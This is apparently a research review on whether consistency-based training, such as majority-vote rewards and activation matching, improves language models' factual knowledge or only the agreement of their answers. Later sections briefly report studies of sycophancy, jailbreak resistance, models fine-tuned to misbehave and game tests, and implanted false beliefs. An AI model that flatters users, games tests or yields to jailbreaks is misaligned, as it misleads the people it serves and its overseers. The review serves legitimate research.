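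Betz and Richardson next prompted each model with claims it held strongly, let it continue the text, and trained it on the result. Among models first trained on texts by groups of 15 authors who disagreed widely and expressed only some of their beliefs, the share of broken rules fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the authors' own texts had no comparable effect. The generated texts sometimes included conclusions the model had given a low probability, and training on those presumably changed its beliefs.

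The experiment had no correct ranking, so it shows only that the models became more coherent. A real example from the same paper shows why coherence may not be enough to correct a model's facts. An older model, XLM-RoBERTa, put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Reversing any one of these answers removes the contradiction. But Berlin is slightly north of Warsaw, and Paris is well south of both, so the first and third answers are wrong, and both must be reversed to get the right order.

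### Training on what the model already knows

Other methods check a model's output against the model's own knowledge instead of comparing several answers with each other. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), three models, all now old, wrote about people, book and film plots, or medical terms. The researchers split the texts into single claims and used a probe to estimate from the model's internal activations whether each claim was true. They discarded the claims the probe rated false and fine-tuned the models on the rest. The table shows the results for biographies written by Mistral-7B.

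| Text used for fine-tuning | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's claims, chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's claims that the probe rates true | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The model did best after training on claims classified as true based on its own activations, even though these were less accurate than the claims checked against Wikipedia. The researchers suggest that training on unfamiliar information, even when it is correct, makes a model more likely to make claims about things it doesn't know.

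But the trained model also wrote much less. Training on randomly chosen claims raised the supported share almost as much as training on Wikipedia, probably in part because shorter answers contain fewer obscure details. Multiplying the share by the number of claims gives roughly 19 supported claims per answer before training and 8 after training with the probe. The probe also needed outside evidence, because the researchers trained it on claims about other people, which they had checked against Wikipedia.

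In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this loss of detail. They sampled eight answers to each question from an untuned model, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and put the supported ones in a checklist. They then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that covered the checklist without contradicting it. A second reward came from a small model trained on the checked claims to estimate whether a claim was true.

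For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of claims that were supported rose from 46.8% to 61.2% on one test. On another, a measure of how many supported facts the answers contained rose from 0.61 to 0.78. Both rewards were necessary, since the checklist alone raised the supported share to only 48.8%. The truth estimate alone raised it to 69.6%, but the measure of coverage fell from 0.66 to 0.37 on a third test.

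For comparison, Li and colleagues included a method that rewards a model for claims it judges to be true, without checking them against Wikipedia. This raised the share of supported claims to 52.0%, but coverage on the second test fell from 0.61 to 0.23, so the model became somewhat more accurate mostly by leaving things out. They acknowledge that keeping a model within its existing knowledge could reinforce its errors, which is why they used Wikipedia to prepare the rewards.

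A model may still know much more than its answers show. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised a Llama model's accuracy on new factual questions from 30% to 46%. This suggests that the model already had many of the facts and needed only to retrieve them. But the training relied on correct answers from outside the model, and a method without them would need another signal that leads to the same facts.

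### Evidence from stronger models

Researchers still train models on generated implications, but mainly to teach them information from outside text. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a Qwen model with fixed weights to list the implications of a supplied passage, then uses the list and the passage together as training text. This resembles the MQuAKE experiment more than the attempt to correct a model's own claims.

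*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent of that attempt on stronger models. The method searches for the labels that fit together best for a set of unlabelled claims. Labels score well if the model can predict each one from all the others, and they lose points for breaking a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the chosen labels.

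On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did about as well after this training as after training on the correct labels. The 8-billion-parameter version did moderately worse than it did with the correct labels. This is better evidence than the CREAK result that a model can learn to recognise true claims without outside labels. It also suggests that the approach works better with more capable models.

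Wen and colleagues' result doesn't show that the training corrected the model's facts. Before the training, the model often did no better than chance at the task, even with a highly optimized prompt, although it learned to do well from correct labels. The model probably learned from the training which of its existing knowledge to use. Their method also generates no implications, and its logical rule is much simpler than the links in Deductive Closure Training.

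*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a theory of why such methods work. Choosing the most coherent answers amounts to choosing the simplest explanation of them, as measured by the pretrained model. The answers will then be accurate only if the truth is the simplest pattern by the model's measure.

Wen and colleagues tested the search for labels that fit together on a rule the model would not find. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The search did no better than random guessing.

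## What happens when a model is rewarded for matching its own majority answer?

A majority-vote reward makes a model more certain of the answers it already gives most often, whether they are right or wrong. On mathematics problems, accuracy often rises at first, sometimes as fast as in training on the true answers, but long training on many problems usually ends in collapse. A theorem explains why the model settles on its first majority answer to a question. Two papers from October 2026 offer explanations for two results the theorem doesn't cover: training on wrong answers can improve accuracy on other problems, and collapse depends on the number of problems. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, and the few results closer to factual knowledge are less encouraging.

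### From votes to rewards

The model samples a group of responses to each question, often between 8 and 64. The method picks the most common final answer, as self-consistency decoding does, and uses it as the training label. Responses that end in this answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Because the method needs no answer key, developers can train the model on the same questions they want it to answer, which is why its inventors called it test-time reinforcement learning in 2025.

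Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and five of the answers are "140 km". Those five each get a reward of 1, and the other three get 0. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.625, from each answer's reward, which leaves +0.375 for each of the five and −0.625 for each of the other three. If all eight answers agree, every difference is zero and the question doesn't change the weights, so the model learns only from questions where its answers differ.

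### Convergence on the first majority answer

He and colleagues worked out where this training leads for a single question. In their analysis, each update maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current model, so a smaller β allows a larger change. If p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer, the best possible update changes it to

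p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. A majority answer that starts with a 60% share (odds of 1.5) rises to 80% (odds of about 4.08) after one update, 92% after two and 97% after three.

A real training step covers only part of this distance. The theorem assumes that each step covers at least some minimum fraction of it and that the majority answer never changes. Under these assumptions, the majority answer's share of responses converges to 100%, and the lines of reasoning that lead to it keep their relative proportions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result, in which the most probable answer comes to dominate whether or not it is correct.

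He and colleagues checked this on four mathematics problems, using 1,024 samples per step to make the vote reliable. On each problem, the most common answer started with 7–15% of the votes, had about 99% after 50 steps, and never lost the lead in between.

The effect on accuracy depends on how often the majority answer is right. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, each with two competing answers. It gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 30. The table shows what optimal updates with β = 1 would do.

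| Updates | Right answer's share, 70 questions | Right answer's share, 30 questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 67% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 69% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Accuracy rises by 16 percentage points, although the model has not corrected any of its wrong majority answers. A vote over many samples would have scored 70% before training, and training has only made a single sample as accurate as that vote. Training has also removed the right answer from the model's samples on the 30 questions. Before training, ten samples on any one of them would have included it more than 99% of the time.

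### When the vote is close

The assumption that the majority answer never changes is doubtful when two answers are almost equally probable. If one has a probability of 55% and the other 45%, the less probable one wins a vote among eight samples about 39% of the time, with ties broken at random. Training rewards whichever answer wins, so a few such wins can make the initially less probable answer the majority permanently.

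Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied these races on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. Three models with up to 7 billion parameters answered with a letter and no reasoning. Luck in the first few votes usually decided the winner. Once an answer had reached 95%, further training never overturned it on any of 1,792 questions.

Training on many questions at once also affected which answer won, because the questions share weights. When the researchers trained a model on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when each question had its own training run. The researchers left out questions on which the model was already nearly certain, so these figures don't describe exam questions in general. For one model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so luck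 in the early votes can lead a model to either a right or a wrong answer.

### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues tested the reward at full scale with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model that had only been pretrained. They trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on problems from three competitions. Early in training, the majority-vote reward matched or beat a reward based on the true answers. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more, but its accuracy on the test problems fell, and so did the accuracy of the majority-vote rewards during training.

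Tuning the training did not prevent this. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the strength of the penalty for changing the model. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. With the most stable settings combined, it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

Other rewards based on a model's own confidence did no better, and majority voting was among the slowest to fail. Rewarding responses for their total probability made them too short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition.

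The timing depended heavily on the model. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while a small Qwen model that had already learned from another model's reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting for three Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the same experiments, a variant that rewarded matching answers to a question and a reworded version of it stayed stable. This may be because a model can more easily become certain of an answer it happens to favour under one wording than come to favour that answer under both.

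He and colleagues also trained the same model for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more.

The theorem doesn't predict this pattern. In the example with 100 questions, the model's answers to each question move towards the initial majority answer for that question, and accuracy levels off at 70% without falling. The fall and its dependence on the number of problems make sense only if training on one problem changes the answers to others.

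### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens within a single problem, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, 100 times over. They rewarded confidence in the whole response instead of agreement with the majority answer, though their theory predicts similar sharpening for both. On 22 problems, the model's most probable response stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The most probable response went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

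They then chose six problems on which the reward mostly favoured wrong responses, and trained the model on each one alone. The model became more confident in its wrong answers, but it also began to solve two other problems, the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the first experiment. The model was therefore already close to solving them, and a general increase in confidence may have been enough.

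A larger experiment used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers was correct, but the model's scores on two separate competition tests had risen.

A model may make gains like these without learning any mathematics from the wrong answers. He et al. cite the explanation that the early improvement comes from learning to present answers in the expected format. Other researchers have found that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so results from Qwen models may not carry over to other model families.

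### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue for looking at the whole batch of problems behind each update. In their main experiment, each update combined the signals from 256 problems. At batch sizes like this, less than 1% of the change in a problem's answers came from its own signal, and the rest came from the other problems.

A wrong label does little damage unless many wrong labels push the model the same way. Suppose 100 wrong labels each push with a strength of 1. Their pushes add up to 100 if they all point the same way, but only to about 10 if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. The useful signal, which many problems share, also grows in proportion to the number of problems. It therefore outweighs independent errors in a large enough batch, but a larger batch doesn't help against shared ones.

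Wilson and colleagues measured the updates for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for sampling noise, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average true-answer update, within the margin of error. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update was still expected to make right answers more likely on 82% of them.

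They also corrupted true labels on purpose. In one test they reversed rewards at random. In another they reversed a similar number by penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones. In this table, 1 means the update still points in the right direction on average, 0 means it is unrelated to that direction, and a negative value means it points away from it. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

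| Rewards reversed | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The errors in the majority labels resembled the random errors. Wilson and colleagues expect the reward to fail where errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions. It would probably fail for a model that made every distance 10% too short, since its wrong labels would all contain the same mistake.

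The training runs support part of the account. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a test set it did not train on. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as drawing new samples without training would produce. This is more than the theorem allows when each problem is considered on its own.

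Most of the improvement was still sharpening. Over the full test set of 500 problems, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 percentage points when the model was rewarded for matching its majority vote, and by 26.2 when it was rewarded for matching the true answer. The accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with the majority-vote reward, but to 84.5% with the true-answer reward. Wilson and colleagues had expected the two kinds of training to stay close at each step and could not fully explain why the results separated. The runs were far too short to test the later collapse.

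### Why more problems can cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the collapse as a race between preferences specific to each problem and a preference shared by all of them. In Ding's mathematical model, each problem has two possible answers and its own adjustable number that favours one of them. Another number shifts all the problems towards the same answer. In a language model, this shared number could represent a preferred format or a habit of answering "yes".

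With N problems, each separate number gets only 1/N of the training signal, so the individual preferences strengthen more slowly as N grows. The shared number gets a signal from every problem, so its growth doesn't slow down. While the model is undecided, a small accidental tilt towards one answer gives that answer a few more votes, which strengthens the tilt. With three samples per vote, training on a problem strengthens the tilt as long as the model's most likely answer has a probability below about 79%, and counteracts it above that. The model stays undecided for longer on a larger set of problems, so the tilt has more time to grow.

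Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems, approximately

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the accidental tilt, λ is how strongly the problems are connected, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Halving λ therefore raises the critical number about fourfold. In simulations with λ = 0.1, the critical number was about 536. Above it, every problem ended with the same answer and accuracy fell to chance, even though 80% of the first majorities were right. That this lies close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw collapse is a coincidence, because Ding chose the value of λ.

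Ding then tested the idea on a small transformer that judged whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed. When Ding added the direction back, collapse returned and became more frequent as the connection grew stronger. These results are good evidence for the mechanism in that network.

The theory predicted individual cases less well. Predictions made before training were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that seemed to be at no risk of collapse collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Preventing the model from favouring one answer overall didn't preserve its accuracy, because another pattern unrelated to the task took over. Ding did not test a language model.

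The two October papers are compatible if shared errors start small and build up. Wilson and colleagues found that errors at different steps were almost unrelated, but that they shared a small component and accumulated slightly faster than purely random errors would. Over hundreds of steps, a component like that could become the kind of tilt Ding describes, but nobody has yet followed a language model through that change.

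### Right answers that disappear

A model's average accuracy can rise even as it gets worse on many problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems while training three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They classed 44.5% of the problems as ones the models could already solve reliably. During training, the models learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before, and became less accurate on 21.6%.

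| Model, on 500 mathematics problems | Learned | Lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Llama's average accuracy on these problems rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though it got worse on more than half of them. The example with 100 questions shows how this can happen. Accuracy rises by 16 points in that example, although the model loses its right answers on 30 questions.

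On the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer initially won about 58% of the votes, but by the last third of training it won almost none. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the extinction window. The majority answer changes often during this period, and once it stops changing, the right answer rarely recovers. The theorem assumes that the majority is stable from the start, which was clearly not the case on these problems.

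This risk is greater on harder problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of problems with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Results also vary within one test. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a small Qwen model learned to give the initial majority answer on some competition problems and even solved some it hadn't solved before, but stopped solving others that it could solve at the start.

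These losses are consistent with Wilson and colleagues' experiments, in which errors cancelled. Lin and colleagues trained the models repeatedly on the same problems, so the same wrong labels could return and accumulate, which Wilson and colleagues name as a likely cause of failure. The losses are also consistent with the stability that He and colleagues found on small sets, because that finding concerns average scores.

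Lin and colleagues reduced the damage without using true answers. Their method gives smaller rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, and a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips many updates once the model has settled on an answer to a contested problem. For Llama, the share of problems that lost accuracy fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, and average accuracy over four tests rose from 24.1% with the ordinary reward to 29.2%. The method can keep the model producing a right answer for longer, but it can't identify which of the competing answers is right.

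### From mathematics to recall of facts

Mathematics suits this reward unusually well. A model can work out an answer afresh each time, and different correct methods lead to the same result, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Learning to reason better on one problem can also help with others. But a model that can't recall where a minor composer was born can't calculate it, and learning another composer's birthplace won't help.

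The closest test of this reward on knowledge questions comes from medicine. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for matching its own majority answer on four sets of multiple-choice questions, including medical exam questions. The average accuracy of single answers rose from 63.5% to 67.1%. In the runs they followed closely, the accuracy of a vote over 16 answers did not rise, while the answers became much less varied. The model had mostly learned to give its majority answer more often.

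Fan and colleagues trained a model on the same mathematics problems in two formats to find out whether the subject or the format was the cause. Accuracy rose steadily when the model had to write the answer itself, but rose only briefly and then collapsed when it had to choose among four options.

The reason is that a wrong label does less harm when wrong answers are scattered. Suppose three of ten responses give the same wrong number, two give the right one, and the other five give five different wrong numbers. Training wrongly rewards the three matching responses and wrongly gives the two right ones nothing. It correctly gives the other five nothing, so half of the rewards are correct. On a multiple-choice question with four options, five responses might choose the same wrong option, two the right one, and three the remaining options. Then only the last three responses get the correct reward.

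Fan and colleagues found that the rewards were right more often than the labels, by 24.6 percentage points when the model wrote its own answers but by only 0.1 points when it chose from four options. Many consistency checks on world knowledge have even fewer possible answers. If a model answers "yes" or "no" to whether one river is longer than another, all wrong responses are the same. When a question asks for a name or a number, wrong answers can vary more, unless most of them repeat a common misconception.

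None of these experiments measures how a majority-vote reward affects the accuracy of plain factual recall. The medical questions mix recall with reasoning, and the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. Hwang and colleagues required immediate answers, but they studied which answer won rather than whether accuracy improved.

*Beyond Reasoning*, which rewarded models for correct answers given without reasoning, allows a rough estimate of how accurate majority labels would be. Before training, a majority vote over 32 samples was only slightly more accurate than a single answer, so the labels would often have been wrong.

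The researchers also trained models separately on facts of different difficulty. Training only on facts that a model already recalled in more than half of 128 samples produced 31% of the full gain. The majority answer to these facts is correct, so a majority-vote reward would have been nearly the same as the true-answer reward. Training only on facts that the model never recalled in 128 samples produced 83% of the full gain, because the right answer occasionally appeared during training and the true-answer reward reinforced it. A majority vote would have rewarded the most common wrong answer instead of the rare right one.

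By this estimate, a majority-vote reward on well-known facts alone might achieve about a third as much as a reward based on true answers. Without an answer key, a developer couldn't reliably separate those facts from the ones the model gets wrong, and would have to train on both. Whether the wrong labels would cancel out, as they mostly did in mathematics, depends on how many of the model's factual errors are in the same direction.

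## Does the training change what the model represents, or only what it says?

Further training often seems to change how a model uses the information it represents more than the information itself. But almost none of the evidence for this comes from self-consistency training on facts, and a search found no study that probed a model's factual representations before and after such training. The training might therefore make the model's representation of the world more precise, link information that the model stores separately, or only teach the model to give consistent answers.

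### Three explanations for better agreement

Suppose training rewards a model for giving consistent answers about distances and directions between cities, and its answers conflict less afterwards. One explanation is that the model has refined a map that both kinds of answer use. Pres and colleagues similarly want factual answers to rest on one internal "world state", so that changing one fact changes every answer that depends on it. If the map had put Innsbruck too far north and training moved it south, the model should also give a better latitude for the city, even though the training included no questions about latitude.

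The model may instead have kept separate records of distances and directions, and learned to use the better one for both kinds of question. Accuracy on those questions could then rise as far as that record allows, but it would not rise on questions that rely on a third record, such as one of which country each town is in.

Alternatively, the model may have learned only a habit that avoids contradictions, such as giving the same default answer to questions that look alike. The habit might spread to new questions, but it would not improve accuracy.

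| What changed | Coordinates read by a probe | Accuracy on the trained kinds of question | Accuracy on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map | closer to the truth | higher | higher if the answer uses the map |
| Links between records | about the same | higher, up to the level of the better record | higher only if the answer uses a linked record |
| A habit of answering alike | about the same | about the same or lower | about the same or lower |

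The table's first row assumes that training corrected the model's map. Training could instead make the map more coherent without making it more accurate, for example if the cities were all misplaced in the same way.

### Training activations to match

Activation consistency training works on a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, developed it to stop irrelevant text in a prompt from affecting the model. They pair a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, with a wrapped prompt that adds something like "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Training then minimizes the average of

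‖h(wrapped prompt, θ) − h(clean prompt, θ₀)‖²,

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, θ is the model's current weights and θ₀ is its weights before training. The clean activations stay fixed as the target. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. These tokens come after the user's opinion, so the model normally carries information about the opinion into their activations. The training removes its influence.

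Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped prompt. This raised the rate at which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying the activations at a single layer raised it to only 65%.

Output training, which fine-tunes the model to answer the wrapped prompt with the text it wrote for the clean one, reduced sycophancy about as much as activation training did. It protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. Jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.7% of the time on average after output training, compared with 38.1% after activation training. But the model trained on outputs answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, while the one trained on activations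 answered 88.3%.

The two methods also had different effects on the model's activations. In the sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, output training moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, even though the answers became more alike. Activation training brought the activations closer together but hardly lowered the loss used in output training. So matching answers are poor evidence that a model has come to represent two questions the same way.

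The training target is whatever activations the model computed for the clean prompt, so matching them doesn't correct any errors they contain. If those activations place Innsbruck 50 km too far north, a perfectly trained model will make the same mistake for every wrapped version of the prompt. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided this by keeping only prompts the model already handled safely. To do the same for facts, a developer would need to know which answers were right.

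The method is also better suited to rewordings of the same question than to contradictions between answers to different questions. A question about Innsbruck's latitude and one about its distance from Munich need different answers, so the model's activations for them should not match throughout the network.

Whether the effects spread to new problems depends on what the training matches. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared output training with three methods that match different internal quantities. The internal methods all worked through a shared pathway in the network, while output training learned a distinct direction. Output training against jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, and one internal method trained against sycophancy also reduced jailbreaks. But when users repeatedly rejected a model's answers, output training nearly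 eliminated its distressed replies, while all three internal methods made them more common. These changes in behaviour don't show whether a model's knowledge of facts improved.

Consistency training can also reinforce the problem it is supposed to remove. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods, including activation training, to 108 models deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. The training reduced sycophancy in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method. It usually reduced other faults, such as gaming a test, but fine-tuning a model on its own outputs without selecting for agreement produced much of the same improvement. An experiment on facts would need the same comparison to show that selecting for agreement caused any improvement.

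### Confidence and confident errors

If a model held a separate record of which of its answers were wrong, training might teach it to use that record. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked for this ability in ten small open models. They used the true answers to train each model to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the correct option. After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on test questions was 0.73, compared with 0.04 when the untrained models stated their confidence in words.

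The models had learned two different signals. On arithmetic questions close to the training data, predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 for one Qwen model. On medical topics left out of training, the same model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy but at 0.94 with how concentrated its answers were. Yax and colleagues measure concentration as

C = 1 − H / log M, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

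where M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. C is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it is certain of one.

This measure, C, can't reveal a confident error because it doesn't depend on which option is correct. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%, C is about 0.88. The model's accuracy on that question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong, but C is the same in both cases. The trained Qwen model therefore predicted high accuracy on many medical questions where it reliably chose a wrong answer.

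Models trained on arithmetic tracked their accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but on science and medicine questions they tracked concentration instead. Yax and colleagues suggest that near the training data, a model learns how well it does on each kind of question, much as an outside observer could. It learns this from the answer key, and the knowledge doesn't extend far beyond the training data. Concentration is available for every question, and the models learned to use it earlier in training.

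Training that rewards agreement makes a model's answers more concentrated, so a model that relied on the signal Yax and colleagues found would also become more confident in its mistakes. Comparing answers to different questions could still expose a confident error, as when a model is sure of three distances that cannot form a triangle, but the signal covers only one question at a time. Yax and colleagues tested small models without reasoning, so larger models may detect more of their own errors.

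### Representations before and after training

*llm coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try*, a forum post, proposes training a model to produce matching outputs or activations for many versions of a prompt. Its author expects this to give the model a more coherent representation of the world. A commenter asks whether the training would do more than make the model's outputs consistent on the surface. Answering that would require examining the model's internals.

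The closest study looked at ordinary post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training, using true and false statements with and without negation. Even before post-training, probes classified the statements as true or false almost perfectly from every model's activations. But several of the pretrained models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

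Laubrock then swapped activations between the two versions of each of four models to find where the repair took place. From about halfway through the network, the repair depended on the activations at the words after the statement, where the model was preparing its answer. In earlier layers, the activations for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model. The repair therefore mostly changed how the models used information they already had. This may explain why training can improve consistency on negation without teaching any facts.

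Better use of existing information doesn't always carry over to new cases. In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, each correctly labelled as written by a person or an AI. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but worse than chance on chat messages. A probe trained on the original model's representations of news texts made the same mistake on the chats. The model had apparently learned to rely on cues that indicate the right answer for news but the wrong one for chats, while its representations of the texts changed little.

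These results are compatible with those of Yax and colleagues because Laubrock used simple statements whose truth the models already represented, while many of the medical questions exposed gaps or false beliefs. Training can teach a model to use a correct representation only if the model already has one.

Training can also change the representation, sometimes making it less accurate. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that presented false claims as true, then applied truth probes to the models. Standard probes, trained on ordinary true and false statements, usually classified the implanted falsehoods as true, but stricter probes could still tell most of them from real facts. A probe's "true" result therefore shows what a model represents as true, and researchers still need an outside source to check whether it is correct.

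Research on several languages suggests that a shared representation is not enough for consistent answers. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tested whether models could match the names of people and places in a fact across languages, such as "Vienna" and "Wien". Versions of Gemma and Llama did so for more than 99% of facts, but Gemma gave consistent answers about only 64% of them and Llama about only 60%. This gap fits the explanation that the links between records are weak.

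Bringing a model's representations of different languages closer together has produced only small gains in accuracy. In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), fine-tuning raised activations for Malayalam by 88% in one layer, but accuracy on science questions in that language rose by only 1.44 percentage points. The paper gives this as a relative gain of 5.47%, which implies that accuracy rose from about 26% to 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports a similar result for encoders, models that represent text but don't generate it.

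### Facts outside the training data

Even without probes, researchers can test whether training improves answers about new things. Calanzone and colleagues used their logic loss to train a model only on broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and its factual score on narrower categories improved greatly. The training seems to have strengthened the link between the categories more than it added new knowledge, because the test assumed that the model already knew which broad category each narrower one belonged to. The model only had to apply a dog's properties to a particular kind of dog. The researchers suggest that the training worked in an earlier test on animals because the new facts were so similar in meaning to the old ones.

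EntailmentBank is a collection of scientific arguments in which statements about subjects such as melting ice lead step by step to a conclusion. In a test on these arguments, models trained on implication failed fewer steps than the original model did. But every statement in the test was true, and a model failed a step only if it accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion. A model that answered "true" to everything would get a perfect score, so the result doesn't show whether the trained models reason better or just agree more often.

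Training on negation alone didn't help with these arguments and sometimes made the results worse. Calanzone and colleagues advise developers to train on the kinds of rule a model will use later, or on all of them together if in doubt. This advice makes sense if training improves particular links, but if it had refined a world model, it should have helped with all the rules that depend on the same facts.

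### A test in geography

Geography suits a direct test because researchers know every true coordinate and can read approximate ones from a model's activations. Models also use these coordinates to answer questions. *More than Correlation* (2023) adjusted the activations for city names so that a probe placed the cities closer to their true positions, and the model became better at naming their countries. When the researchers gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires, its predictions shifted from Asian to South American countries. A more accurate internal map should therefore improve at least some answers.

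Two studies show that training on relations between places can change that map but does not always do so. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on distances and directions between unnamed places and known ones. Afterwards, the models could answer other kinds of questions about the unnamed places, so they had evidently learned where the places were. GPT-4 was much better at this than GPT-3.5.

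Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found that the result depends on the kind of question. Park trained a small transformer from scratch on seven geometric tasks, including distances, angles and compass directions, using 5,075 real cities. The model was never given coordinates, but it formed a recognisable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on correct answers about them, one task at a time.

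After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new Atlantic cities in all the other tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. Fine-tuning on distances together with another task gave worse results than fine-tuning on the other task alone. When the fine-tuning included distances, a probe trained on the ordinary cities also misplaced the new ones by almost ten times as much as when it didn't. A model that had learned about the Atlantic cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location didn't cause the errors.

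The distance training had apparently created a record outside the shared map, although every answer it used was correct. Park cautions that the model was small and that the cause is unknown. The GPT models may have done better because they were much larger or because they learned directions along with distances. Both studies gave the models correct answers, so neither tested whether making a model's answers consistent, without giving it correct ones, can improve its map.

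To test that, researchers would ask a language model for distances and directions between many cities in separate conversations, and reward it only for how well its answers fit one map. Before and after training, they would use probes to estimate each city's coordinates from the model's activations, and measure the error in kilometres. They would need a new probe after training, since the old one might fail only because the activations had shifted. They would also have to train both probes on cities other than the ones being tested, so that the probes could not memorise the right locations.

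The error in kilometres matters because common measures can miss some mistakes. *Location-Aware Language Models via Secondary Embeddings* (2026), which adds external location data to a model, checks the result by correlating distances between the model's representations with real distances. A map with every distance 10% too short would still have a perfect correlation.

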